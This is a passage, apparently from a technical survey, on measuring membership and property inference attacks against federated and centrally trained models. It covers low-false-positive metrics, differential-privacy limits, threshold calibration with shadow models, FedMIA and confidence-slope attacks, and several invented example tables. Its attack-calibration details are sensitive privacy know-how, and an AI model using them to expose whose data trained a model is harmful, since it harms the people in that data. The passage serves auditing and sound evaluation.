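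**FPR at a fixed TPR** suits an attacker who wants to find most members and needs to know what share of non-members the attack will wrongly flag. *Res-MIA* (2026) fixes the true positive rate at 80% in a test on a federated image classifier. At that rate, a loss-based attack wrongly flagged 38% of non-members, and an attack based on the uncertainty of the model's prediction flagged 45%.

**TNR at a low FNR** is the share of non-members that an attack can rule out while keeping the false negative rate (FNR), the share of members it misses, close to zero. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for screening, for example when a copyright owner wants a list of every work a model may have used and will check the list afterwards. Against a CIFAR-100 classifier, one of the paper's strongest attacks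 found 8.9% of members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, and ruled out 60.7% of non-members at an FNR of 0.1%. At the same error rates, another attack found only 0.24% of members but ruled out 47.4% of non-members. Its balanced accuracy was 80.5%, so most of its success came from parts of the curve outside the low-FPR region.

For the three invented attacks, the measures give these results:

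| Measure | A: everyone shifts slightly | B: 5% of members exposed | C: 5% of non-members excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.48% | 5.1% | 0.11% |
| Average TPR up to 1% FPR | 1.8% | 5.5% | 0.53% |
| FPR at 80% TPR (lower is better for the attacker) | 63% | 79% | 76% |
| TNR at 0.1% FNR | 0.48% | 0.11% | 5.1% |

### The limit from differential privacy

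Low false positive rates have a direct connection to differential privacy. As the previous section explained, the strict guarantee keeps TPR/FPR at or below $e^\varepsilon$. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) defines it by comparing the results of training on two "neighbouring" datasets, which differ by one record. The more common $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ version adds a small allowance $\delta$, so

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta.$$

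Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a matching limit on the TNR, $\mathrm{TNR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FNR} + \delta$. When $\delta = 0$, the two limits keep the ROC curve on or below two straight lines that meet where the FPR is $1/(1+e^\varepsilon)$ and the TPR is $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$. The highest possible AUC is the area under those lines, which is also $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$.

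| $\varepsilon$, with $\delta = 0$ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.98 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 1 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the highest possible AUC is 0.525, the same as attack B's. But the guarantee would rule out B unless $\delta$ were at least 0.05, because B exposes 5% of members with no false positives, and the TPR can't exceed $\delta$ when the FPR is zero. The NIST exercise used a $\delta$ of 0.00001.

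An auditor can rearrange the inequality to estimate the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with an attack's results, $\ln[(\mathrm{TPR}-\delta)/\mathrm{FPR}]$. With $\delta$ close to zero, B's result at 0.1% FPR gives a lower bound of 3.9, while its AUC gives only 0.1. For A, the bounds are 1.6 and 0.57. Allowing for sampling error in a real audit would lower all four. The members and non-members must also come from the same source, since an attack that recognises the source can exceed the limit even when the guarantee holds.

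A large $\varepsilon$ barely limits the true positive rate. With $\delta$ near zero, the inequality restricts it only when the false positive rate is below $e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is 0.0045% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and about $10^{-87}$ at $\varepsilon = 200$. Checking for a false positive rate below 0.0045% would take about 66,000 non-members with no false positives, and de Carvalho Bertoli's test on Client 4 had 103 non-members.

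### Which attacks a guarantee covers

The limit applies to whatever unit the guarantee protects. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes the user-level version as standard, meaning that neighbouring datasets differ by everything one user contributed. Some guarantees are weaker, such as the one for a dataset on web links that Facebook released, which covers single actions. If two datasets differ by $\lambda$ records, a record-level guarantee weakens from $e^\varepsilon$ to $e^{\lambda\varepsilon}$, as *Hybrid-PDP* explains. In the handwriting experiment by Suri and colleagues, each member had about 70 training images, so $\varepsilon = 4$ per image amounts to about 280 per person.

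Record-level differential privacy gives even weaker protection against property inference. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) defines the attack's target as the distribution that the training data came from, not the individual records. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 records and the attacker wants to know whether 45% or 55% of its patients are women. The two possible datasets differ by about 1,000 records, so even with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per record, the limit on TPR/FPR is $e^{100}$, which is too large to constrain the attack. Differentially private training is designed to preserve such overall patterns while hiding single records, so a model can satisfy a strict record-level guarantee and still reveal the proportion of women.

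Other guarantees do cover properties. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) tests an attack that guesses whether 45% or 55% of the people in a dataset have a certain level of income. The attack was right 75% of the time on unprotected statistics and close to 50% of the time after enough noise was added to hide the property itself. Resisting this attack doesn't guarantee protection against others, so the paper also proves a formal limit.

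In federated learning, a participant-level guarantee limits both membership and property inference against one participant, because neighbouring datasets differ by that participant's entire contribution. Replacing Bob's photos with a set that lacks Alice removes one contribution and adds another, so the strict guarantee gives $\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{2\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}$ for an attacker trying to detect Alice in Bob's data. The guarantee gives no useful limit for a property spread over many participants, such as the share of women among all users. The noise must also be added before the attacker sees the update, so noise that the server adds after receiving individual updates protects against outsiders and other participants but not against the server.

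### What federated-learning papers report

Papers from 2025 and 2026 don't follow a single convention. *United We Defend*, published at USENIX Security in 2026, reports both AUC and the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026), a study of satellite and aerial photos, also uses both kinds of measure. It argues that attacks on models like those it studies tend to have low AUCs, so AUC alone is a poor way to compare the attacks.

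*Res-MIA* reports AUC, accuracy, and the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 80%. It prefers AUC because the threshold may vary between deployments. The loss-based attack had an AUC of 0.75, an accuracy of 0.69, and a false positive rate of 38% when the true positive rate was 80%. Those two rates give a balanced accuracy of 0.71, so the reported accuracy must come from a different, slightly worse threshold, or from unequal numbers of members and non-members.

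*FPLIER* (Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets hospitals look jointly for patterns of gene activity, and reports only AUC for attacks on it. The attack during training was almost perfect when there were fewer samples than genes, and its AUC fell to around 0.5 when there were more. The paper describes this as approaching random guessing, but an AUC near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that an attack is guessing. As Attack B shows, an attack with an AUC of 0.525 can fully expose one member in 20. A low-FPR figure would be meaningless for the smallest kidney cancer group, though, because only about nine of its 91 samples were held out as non-members. With so few, even the AUC of a guessing attack could easily fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

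*Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* reports ROC curves and AUCs for attacks on federated language models, with many of the AUCs at or near 1. An AUC of exactly 1 means that every member outscored every non-member, so the true positive rate is 100% at any false positive rate. An AUC of 0.99 doesn't guarantee detection at low false positive rates. If 1% of non-members outscored all members and the rest scored below them, the AUC would be 0.99, but the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate would be zero.

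Some papers still rely on accuracy. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.897 on hospital records for an attacker who sends manipulated updates, compared with 0.643 for a passive attack. *FedMeNF* (2025) uses accuracy on 40 test images to score a property attack that guesses the type of car a client owns.

### Comparing results between papers

Attacks in the same table were usually tested on the same model, members and non-members, so a reader can compare them on whichever measure the table gives. A result on one measure gives only a range for another. If an attack's best balanced accuracy is 0.60, its true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than 20 percentage points at any threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it could identify anywhere from none of the members to 20.1% of them. At the same false positive rate, an accuracy of 0.897 allows any true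 positive rate up to about 80%, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members and the threshold that maximizes accuracy.

If the ROC curve is concave, the AUC also limits the share of members that an attack can expose without false positives. This limit is $2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1$, or 5% for an AUC of 0.525. Real curves aren't always concave. In the test of differentially private clients, an AUC of 0.54 would imply a limit of 8%, but Loss-Series found 15.6% of members with almost no false positives.

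Two papers can use the same measure and still not be comparable. On CIFAR-100, Carlini and colleagues report that LiRA identified 27.6% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, while Chen and colleagues report 2.5%. The two papers used different networks, and Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models, while Chen and colleagues used five for attacks that needed them. In federated tests, results also depend on how the data are divided among clients. *United We Defend* found that FedMIA-II's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 12.6% when clients had similar data to 76% when their mixes of classes were very different, while its AUC rose only from 0.83 to 0.96.

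Papers also differ in the false positive rate they use. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) uses 5%, at which random guessing finds 5% of members. *ImpMIA* goes down to 0.01%, where its attack found 2.76% of members and a rival with similar average scores found 0.11%. Dividing these true positive rates by the false positive rate shows that *ImpMIA*'s attack found 276 times as many members as chance, and the rival 11 times as many. But this ratio usually grows as the threshold becomes stricter, so it doesn't make results at 5% and 0.01% comparable. Reading a true positive rate off the ROC curve also requires setting the threshold using the true membership labels, which a real attacker would not have.

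## Setting a threshold without knowing the answers

An evaluator needs the true labels to draw a ROC curve. To find the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the evaluator raises the threshold until only 0.1% of the non-members score above it, then finds the fraction of members above it. An attacker has to choose the threshold in advance, so the false positive rate it achieves may differ from the one it intended.

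The same error matters more at a strict threshold. Suppose that non-members' scores are normally distributed and the attacker sets the threshold half a standard deviation too low. An intended false positive rate of 10% becomes 22%, but an intended rate of 0.1% becomes 0.48%, nearly five times as high. For attack B from the previous section, which exposes 5% of members, the increase from 0.1% to 0.48% cuts precision from 34% to 10% at a base rate of 1%.

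### Practising on shadow models

An attacker can choose a threshold using models whose training data it knows. In Jayaraman and colleagues' procedure, the attacker trains its own models to resemble the target and picks the threshold that should keep the false positive rate below a chosen maximum.

Using one threshold for every model and record works badly because some records are easier than others. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) illustrates this with two models and two records. A constant threshold gave the wrong answer in all four cases, while an attack that adapted its threshold to the model and the record was right in all four.

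LiRA's score adjusts for each record through the likelihood ratio described earlier. The online version of the attack uses some shadow models trained with the record and some trained without it. The offline version needs less compute because it uses only models trained without the record, and it measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member.

If the likelihood ratio were exact, the attacker could combine it with the base rate to get a probability of membership and would not need to calibrate a threshold. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule of this kind, but the exact calculation is intractable and has to be approximated. LiRA's ratio is approximate too. A normal curve fitted to a hundred or so scores gives poor estimates of the probability of events that happen once in 100,000 cases.

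### Precision with a realistic threshold

Jebreel and colleagues, whose re-evaluation of LiRA gave some of the precision figures above, tested a strong attacker that can train 256 shadow models on data from the same source as the target's. They trained 256 models per dataset, each on about half of the records, so that every record was used to train exactly 128 models. Each model served in turn as the target. For an intended false positive rate of 0.001%, they compared a threshold set on the target's own scores, using the true membership labels, with the median of the thresholds set the same way for the other 255 models.

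They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The first was ordinary training. The second added measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images and randomly switching off parts of the network. The third also used transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on a large image collection. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% with the first method to 94.1% with the second and 97.0% with the third.

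The results for online LiRA were as follows, with standard deviations across targets:

| Training | Threshold set on | Achieved TPR | Achieved FPR | Precision at 1% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Target | 3.96% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Shadow models | 3.99% | 0.002 ± 0.003% | 94.7 ± 6.1% | 99.5 ± 0.7% | 99.9 ± 0.1% |
| Against overfitting | Target | 0.25% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
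| Against overfitting | Shadow models | 0.22% | 0.033 ± 0.466% | 66.5 ± 34.9% | 90.9 ± 12.2% | 98.4 ± 5.3% |
| With transfer learning | Shadow models | 0.08% | 0.017 ± 0.045% | 49.1 ± 44.9% | 70.8 ± 30.4% | 91.5 ± 12.4% |

The 100% figures follow from how the evaluator had to set the threshold. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, so one false positive would give a rate of 0.004%, above the intended 0.001%. The evaluator therefore had to place the threshold above every non-member, which left only members to flag. Finding no false positives among 25,000 non-members shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.012%. At a rate of 0.012%, precision for the model trained against overfitting would be about 17% if 1% of the records tested were members.

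Chance alone would produce most of the drop in precision with shadow thresholds, which Jebreel and colleagues attribute to thresholds that transfer poorly between models. The median threshold is high enough to exclude every non-member in about half of the models, so about half of the targets should have no false positives. Suppose the attack flags 50 members of each target. With no false positives, its precision is 100%. With one, it is 34% at a base rate of 1% and 85% at 10%. If the number of false positives follows a Poisson distribution, the average precision is about 65% at a base rate of 1% and 90% at 10%, close to the measured 66.5% and 90.9%. The predicted spread at a base rate of 1% is 36 points, also close to the measured 34.9.

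But the thresholds sometimes failed badly. The false positive rate had a mean of 0.033% and a standard deviation of 0.466%, which suggests a few extreme cases. One target with a rate of about 7.5%, and almost no false positives on the other 255, would produce both numbers. On that target, the attack would have flagged nearly 1,900 non-members instead of none. Averaging precision across targets counts that failure as only one bad result in 256. Calculating precision from the average true and false positive rates instead gives 43% when the base rate is 10% and 6% when it is 1%.

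LiRA was more dependable when it used one estimate of variance for all records instead of a separate one for each. Against the same models, this version had a false positive rate of 0.002 ± 0.003%, with a precision of 80.1% at a base rate of 1% and 96.7% at 10%. It also found nearly three times as many members.

A less strict target for the false positive rate is easier to hit but allows more false positives. Thresholds aimed at 0.001% typically differed from their median by 27%, compared with 7.5% for thresholds aimed at 0.1%. But at the 0.1% target, online LiRA's precision against the models trained to avoid overfitting was only 21.6% at a base rate of 1% and 72.8% at a base rate of 10%.

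In an extreme example from the experiments, two attacks also rank in opposite order by AUC and by detection at a low false positive rate. Against those same models, the offline attack with a single variance estimate had an AUC of 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Yet with the threshold set on the target, it found 1.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15 times as many as chance. A plain loss threshold had a higher AUC, 0.56, but found 0.11% of members at that rate, about the same as chance.

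### Would the attack flag the same records again?

Jebreel and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, changing only the random seeds. Each run again had 256 models, and a record counted as flagged in a run if the attack caught it in at least one model. They then divided the number of records flagged in every run by the number flagged in at least one run.

| Intended FPR | Flagged in both of two runs | Flagged in at least one of the two | Flagged in all 12 runs | Flagged in at least one of the 12 | Agreement across all 12 |
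|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 954 | 2,142 | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 4,239 | 8,454 | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |

The 7.6% figure overstates how erratic the attack is, because the number of records flagged at least once grows with every run added. At the stricter setting, a run flagged about 1,550 records on average. About 62% of these reappeared in any given second run, and 24% appeared in all 12. But pooling 256 models hides a lot of variation between individual models. On average, the attack caught a flagged record in fewer than one in ten of the models trained on it.

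The ranking of records was steadier than the flagged sets. When Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 records by how far apart their member and non-member scores were, the rankings from two runs had an average rank correlation of 0.835. Of the 500 most exposed records in one run, about 330 were also in the top 500 of another, and most of the others fell just below the cut-off.

A developer who wants to protect the most exposed records therefore can't find them reliably from one training run. Variation between runs matters less to an attacker, who faces one particular model and can exploit any record it exposes, even one that retraining would have hidden.

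### What a collaborative attacker can calibrate on

Jebreel and colleagues trained their models centrally, and their attacker could only query the finished model. Their low detection rates may not carry over to collaborative learning, where the attacker also sees updates from many rounds. They warn that access to gradients can increase leakage. A strict threshold is still hard to set in collaborative learning, because few non-members lie in the tail.

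Shadow models are also harder to make in collaborative learning. Training 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours. To imitate a federated run, an attacker would have to simulate every participant, including those whose data it has never seen.

Any records that a participant held back from training are non-members of the joint model, as long as no other participant has copies. The participant can score these records on the real model without training anything. With 3,000 of them, it could check a false positive rate of 0.1%. The result applies to the target's non-members only if the two participants' data are similar. In the earlier example of the heart clinic, a threshold set on general medical reviews would be too low.

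Auxiliary data from another source have the same weakness. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) studies a form of federated learning in which the server can query clients' models but knows little about their data. When the reference model's data had a different distribution from the target's, the attacker could not separate members from non-members by comparing the two models' predictions. LiRA's AUC also fell by 20 percentage points when Lassila and colleagues attacked a model of a citation network using shadow models whose architecture and training procedure differed from the target's.

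*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* avoids shadow models. The attacker queries the target model on non-members that resemble the tested image, either real images of the same class or synthetic variations. Their scores indicate how the image would score if the model had not trained on it. The neighbours must not be too similar, because a model that has memorised an image also tends to score near-copies of it highly. Scoring the neighbours on an early version of the model reduces this problem. The paper recommends early versions mainly for developers who audit their own models, but every participant in federated learning receives them anyway.

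However, the paper reports the best result for synthetic neighbours across 36 combinations of image-generation settings, and picks the early version with the highest leakage. An attacker could not make those choices without knowing the answers.

### Using the other participants' updates

A server has another substitute for shadow models, since it receives updates from participants that did not train on the tested record. Zhu and colleagues designed the FedMIA attack around this:

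1. In each round, the server measures how well every participant's update fits the record. *United We Defend* calls the version that uses the record's loss FedMIA-I, and the version that compares the update's direction with the record's gradient FedMIA-II.
2. It fits a normal distribution to the measurements from participants other than the target. First it discards any that are more than three standard deviations above the mean, in case one of those participants trained on the record.
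3. It calculates what share of this distribution lies below the target's measurement, or above it in the case of loss.
4. It averages these shares over all rounds and answers "member" if the average exceeds a threshold $\delta$.

With ten participants, the usual number in the experiments, the second step never discards anything, because none of nine values can be more than $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, standard deviations from their mean. This probably does little harm. Zhu and colleagues assume that participants' records don't overlap, so if another participant has the record, the target doesn't, and keeping that participant's high value only makes a false positive less likely.

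The next table compares FedMIA with attacks that use the same kind of signal, but only from the target. It shows the share of members each attack finds at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Model and data | Loss, target only | FedMIA-I | Gradient direction, target only | FedMIA-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% | 67.0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 16.8% | 57.4% | 44.0% | 68.7% |
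| AlexNet, skin photos | 22.8% | 48.2% | 41.0% | 62.3% |
| ResNet18, skin photos | 32.2% | 35.6% | 19.9% | 31.8% |

The other participants' updates helped in every case, though not always by much. Success depends heavily on the set-up. When Zhu and colleagues attacked an image generator trained on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, FedMIA-II found only 4.5% of members at the same false positive rate.

FedMIA calibrates the score, but Zhu and colleagues take the threshold $\delta$ as given and get their detection rates from ROC curves. In theory the server could calculate $\delta$. If the normal distribution fitted perfectly, a non-member's share in any round would be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 300 independent rounds, the average would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.017, so $\delta = 0.55$ would give a false positive rate of about 0.1%. But if each record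 got the same share in every round, $\delta$ would have to be 0.999 to get the same rate. Real rounds fall between these two cases, so the server needs some known non-members to find the right value.

The method also assumes that other participants' updates resemble what the target would have sent without the record. When Zhu and colleagues gave participants very different mixes of classes, the detection rate with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 rose from 68.7% to 98.9% for FedMIA-II and from 16.8% to 95.4% for the loss-based attack on the target alone. They point out that if a client holds only one class, the label alone is a strong guide to membership.

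FedMIA needs individual updates from several participants. It can't work with only two, and secure aggregation blocks it.

### Following a record over the rounds

Chang and colleagues use a signal that any participant can compute from the joint models it receives. A model's confidence in the correct label tends to rise faster for members than for non-members. If $c_u$ is the confidence in round $u$, the score after $t$ rounds is the slope of the best-fitting straight line,

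$$b_t = \frac{\sum_{u=1}^{t}(u-\bar u)\,c_u}{\sum_{u=1}^{t}(u-\bar u)^2},$$

where $\bar u$ is the average round number. For example, suppose the confidence for a member over five rounds is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a slope of 0.18. A non-member with 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 has a slope of 0.07. An easy non-member that starts at 0.90 and ends at 0.95 has a slope close to zero, although its final confidence is the highest of the three. The slope therefore makes some allowance for easy records without any shadow models.

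A participant with more computing power can add reference models, also called shadow models, but it can train them only on its own data. In an example by Chang and colleagues, the participant has only pictures of trucks while the others have pictures of dogs. They solve this by training each reference model partly on the participant's data and partly to imitate the outputs of the model under attack.

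They tested both methods with four participants on CIFAR-100, against the models that participants send to the server:

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | Computing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA with 16 reference models | 3.1% | 15.2% | 76 seconds |
| Slope of confidence | 12.8% | 54.4% | 1.2 seconds |
| Slope with 16 imitating reference models | 32.4% | 62.6% | 94 seconds |

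LiRA was at a disadvantage here because it used a single snapshot of the model and far fewer than 256 reference models. The models were also badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on training images and 34% on new ones. On a set of simple medical images that the joint model classified almost perfectly, the slope attack found 1.9% of members at a false positive rate of 2%, no better than chance.

Chang and colleagues designed the method for a participant that wants to audit its own risk before sending another update. The participant knows which of its records are members, so it tries many thresholds and reports the highest true positive rate it finds with the false positive rate within its limit. This is a sensible way to estimate the most an attacker could learn, but an outside attacker couldn't choose the threshold this way.

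Their experiments use the separate non-members only to produce a list of thresholds to try. When these non-members came from SVHN, a set of house-number photos, the slope attack on CIFAR-10 found 3.9% of members at a false positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 6.5% when they came from CIFAR-10. The auditor chose the final threshold using the true labels, so this result doesn't show that an attacker could achieve a 0.5% false positive rate by setting its threshold on house-number photos.

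Choosing the signal is a similar problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that the auditor compute slopes for confidence, loss and a rescaled version of the model's output, then report the best result. On CIFAR-100 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the confidence slope found 12.8% of members, but an attacker who picked loss would have found 0.0%, and one who picked the rescaled output 0.1%.

### A procedure for testing a threshold

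An evaluator can measure what an attacker would achieve as follows:

1. Set aside calibration data of a kind the attacker could have, such as one participant's unused records or a simulated training run. Keep them separate from the test records, and separate the people too if the unit is a person.
2. Use only the calibration data to choose the signal, the rounds, any other settings and the threshold. Placing a threshold at a false positive rate of 0.1% takes several thousand non-members, since 1,000 would put only one above it.
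3. Apply the fixed threshold to the test records. Report the achieved true and false positive rates next to the intended false positive rate, and precision at several base rates.
4. Repeat the whole experiment with new seeds and a new division of data among participants. Report every run, or at least the median, the spread and the worst case.
5. Give the result with the threshold set on the target as well, labelled as an upper limit.

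Here are five invented runs with an intended false positive rate of 0.1%, each tested on 1,000 members and 10,000 non-members:

| Run | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Achieved FPR | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 8 | 0.08% | 39% |
| 2 | 52 | 12 | 0.12% | 30% |
| 3 | 48 | 9 | 0.09% | 35% |
| 4 | 51 | 11 | 0.11% | 32% |
| 5 | 70 | 160 | 1.60% | 4% |

The average of the five precisions is 28%, but pooling the counts from all five runs gives 12%, because most of the false positives came from the fifth run. An evaluator who published only the first four runs would have missed most of the false positives.

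An attacker has no labels to reveal such a failure, but the number of flagged records can be a warning. Among 10,000 candidates, a false positive rate of 0.1% should produce about ten false positives. If the attack flags 15 people, most of them are probably non-members, and if it flags 100, about 90 are probably members. An attacker can make this estimate without knowing the base rate, but the false positive rate has to be right. With a fixed threshold, an attacker in the fifth run would see well over 150 flags where it expected about 15, and should suspect that the threshold is wrong before trusting the flags. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that limits the expected share of non-members among the records it flags.

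## Measuring what an attack learns about a dataset's properties

A membership attacker who searches 10,000 candidates for a few members needs a strict threshold. Someone who wants to know whether most of a rival hospital's patients are women asks a single question, and either answer may be useful. Property inference covers three tasks, each with its own measures:

| Task | Example | One trial | Usual measure | Score for guessing |
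|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a property in a batch | Does this batch contain photos of Alice? | A batch | AUC | 0.5 |
| Tell two possible datasets apart | Are 40% or 60% of the patients women? | A training run | Distinguishing accuracy | 50% |
| Estimate a proportion | What share of the patients are women? | A training run | Squared or absolute error | Depends on the guess |

One training run contains thousands of batches, so an evaluator can collect many trials for the first task. For the other two, each trial requires training another model.

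### How much of the batch has the property

The near-perfect AUCs reported earlier for race and eyewear came from batches in which either every photo had the property or none did. Melis and colleagues also tested mixed batches. In one experiment, the parties trained a gender classifier on FaceScrub, a set of face photos labelled by person, and the attacker looked for one of five people. Half of the target's batches included that person, who made up between 10% and 90% of the photos in them. For three of the five people, the AUC was above 0.8 when the person was in half of the photos, and it approached 1 at higher shares. On Yelp reviews, the AUC was above 0.95 for every author tested, even when the author had written only 30% of the reviews in the batch.

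An AUC for mixed batches is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the photos in each batch have the property. In a batch of 32, a share of one half means 16 photos of the same person. If Alice appears in only one photo, her share is about 3%, well below the lowest share in the experiment. If an evaluator counts every batch with any photo of Alice as a positive, and most of those batches contain a dozen photos of her, the AUC will overstate how well the attack detects a single photo. It is better to report a separate AUC for each share.

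AUC works well for comparing defences on the same batches. On the corpus of student writing, the attacker tried to infer whether a batch's authors came from Antwerp. When participants shared only 10% of their gradients, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.84, so the attack ranked a batch without the property above a batch with it 16% of the time instead of 7%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the attack stronger. Increasing the dropout rate from 10% to 90% raised the AUC from 0.94 to 0.99.

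### More participants and fewer trials

With more than two participants, the attacker sees only the combined update of all the others. Melis and colleagues tested this with up to 30 participants, giving data with the property only to the target and the attacker. With 12 participants, the AUC was still around 0.8 on two image tasks, and it fell as more joined. If each of the other 11 participants uses a batch of 32, the update covers 352 photos, and at most 32 (9%) have the property. Identifying authors was again easier, and for some authors the AUC hardly fell even with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

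Model averaging makes the attack harder still, because each participant's update covers its whole dataset. Melis and colleagues tested the attack with three or five participants, and photos of one person made up 80% of the target's data. They ran eight trials with the person present and eight controls without them. For two people, the attack's scores were much higher when the person was present.

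Suppose a threshold perfectly separated the eight trials from the eight controls. Random scores would do this once in 12,870 times, so the result would be strong evidence that the attack detects something, but weak evidence about its error rates. With no false positives in eight controls, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 31%, by the formula used earlier for non-members. By the same calculation, the true positive rate could be as low as 69%. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 control runs. With so few trials, an evaluator can report the individual scores and the balanced accuracy with its confidence interval, but not the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

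More runs with the same two people would not show how often the attack works on other people. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the same method failed to detect two other faces. If these four people were a random sample, success on two of them would be compatible with the attack working on anywhere from 7% to 93% of people.

Low-FPR measures also weight a false "yes" more heavily than a false "no". This is often reasonable when the question is whether Alice is in the dataset. But if the question is whether 40% or 60% of patients are women, the choice of which answer to call positive is arbitrary, and swapping the labels turns every false positive into a false negative. Accuracy over equal numbers of both cases weights the two errors equally.

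### When a property appears, and in whose data

An attacker who follows the updates over time may learn when the training data changed. In one test by Melis and colleagues, batches of photos showing people of the same gender appeared only between rounds 500 and 1,500 of 2,500, and the attack's scores clearly rose and fell with them. In another, two people took turns appearing in the target's photos. As a control, the attacker also looked for a third person who never appeared, and that person's scores stayed very low throughout, so the scores did not simply rise whenever a new face arrived.

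In a third experiment, a participant whose photos all showed one person joined halfway through, at round 250. Melis and colleagues write that the "AUC scores" were around 0 beforehand and rose almost to 1 afterwards. But AUC compares positives with negatives, so it is undefined for a period in which no update has the property. An AUC of 0 would also mean that every positive scored below every negative, which an attacker could turn into a perfect result by reversing the answers. The numbers are presumably the classifier's scores, which can be close to 0 when it detects no sign of the person.

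A better evaluation would compute a single AUC over the updates from both periods, or fix a threshold in advance and report how many rounds the attack takes to detect the newcomer and how many false alarms it raises per 1,000 rounds. The experiment also needs a control in which the newcomer has no photos of the person, because adding a third participant changes the combined update whatever data they hold.

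Detecting a property does not necessarily reveal whose data has it. The attacker sees a sum of updates, and the same sum could result from one participant having all the photos of Alice or from several having a few each. Suppose an attacker in a group of 12 is certain that exactly one other participant has photos of Alice, but knows nothing else. Its guess at which one would be right one time in 11 on average. Melis and colleagues suggest that outside information could help, such as knowing which participant is Alice's friend or who had just joined when her photos appeared. Attribution therefore needs its own score, which in this example should be compared with the one-in-11 accuracy of guessing. A server that receives each update separately doesn't have this problem.

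### The two-distribution game

To test whether an attack can tell two possible datasets apart, Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, adapt the membership game of Yeom and colleagues:

1. The attacker picks two versions of a known population to compare, for example one in which a share $\alpha_0$ of people are women and one in which the share is $\alpha_1$.
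2. The trainer flips a fair coin to choose a version, draws a dataset from it and trains a model.
3. The attacker examines the model and says which version the trainer used.

Distinguishing accuracy is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct. Random guessing scores 50%, and an accuracy of 75% corresponds to an advantage of 0.5. The attacker tries to identify the source of the data, not the exact records. In the original version of the game, the attacker sees only the finished model, but Suri and Evans note that an evaluator could adapt it to federated learning by giving the attacker more information.

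Accuracy in this game is hard to interpret without the two proportions. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) tests a defence on datasets drawn entirely from one demographic group or entirely from another. This is a demanding test for a defence because it gives the attacker the largest possible difference to detect, but it provides little evidence about whether an attack could tell 45% from 55%. *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) describes an attacker who chooses among three splits, 10:90, 50:50 and 90:10, so guessing is right only a third of the time.

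The two versions of the dataset must differ only in the property being inferred. Suri and Evans re-ran an attack by Ganju and colleagues that distinguished models trained on census data with 38% women from models trained on data with 65% women. The attack was right 97% of the time under the original conditions, where the attacker's data overlapped with the trainer's and changing the share of women could also change the dataset's size and mix of labels. After Suri and Evans removed the overlap and these other differences, accuracy fell to 62%. They concluded that the attack had mostly been detecting something other than the share of women.

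The overlap alone can invalidate a test. In an experiment on computer networks, the attack was almost perfect when both sides drew their data from the same pool, even though the attacker had trained on only ten models. Without overlap, the same kind of attack was right about 51% of the time. A much simpler test, which checks whether the model is more accurate on data from one version or the other, was right 63% of the time.

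### Converting accuracy into a number of records

It is easier to tell 20% from 90% than 20% from 30%, so equal accuracies on different pairs don't indicate equally strong attacks. Suri and Evans propose a measure, $n_{\text{leaked}}$, to put them on a common scale. It is meant to be the number of records that an attacker would have to see directly to do as well as the attack. For an accuracy $\omega$,

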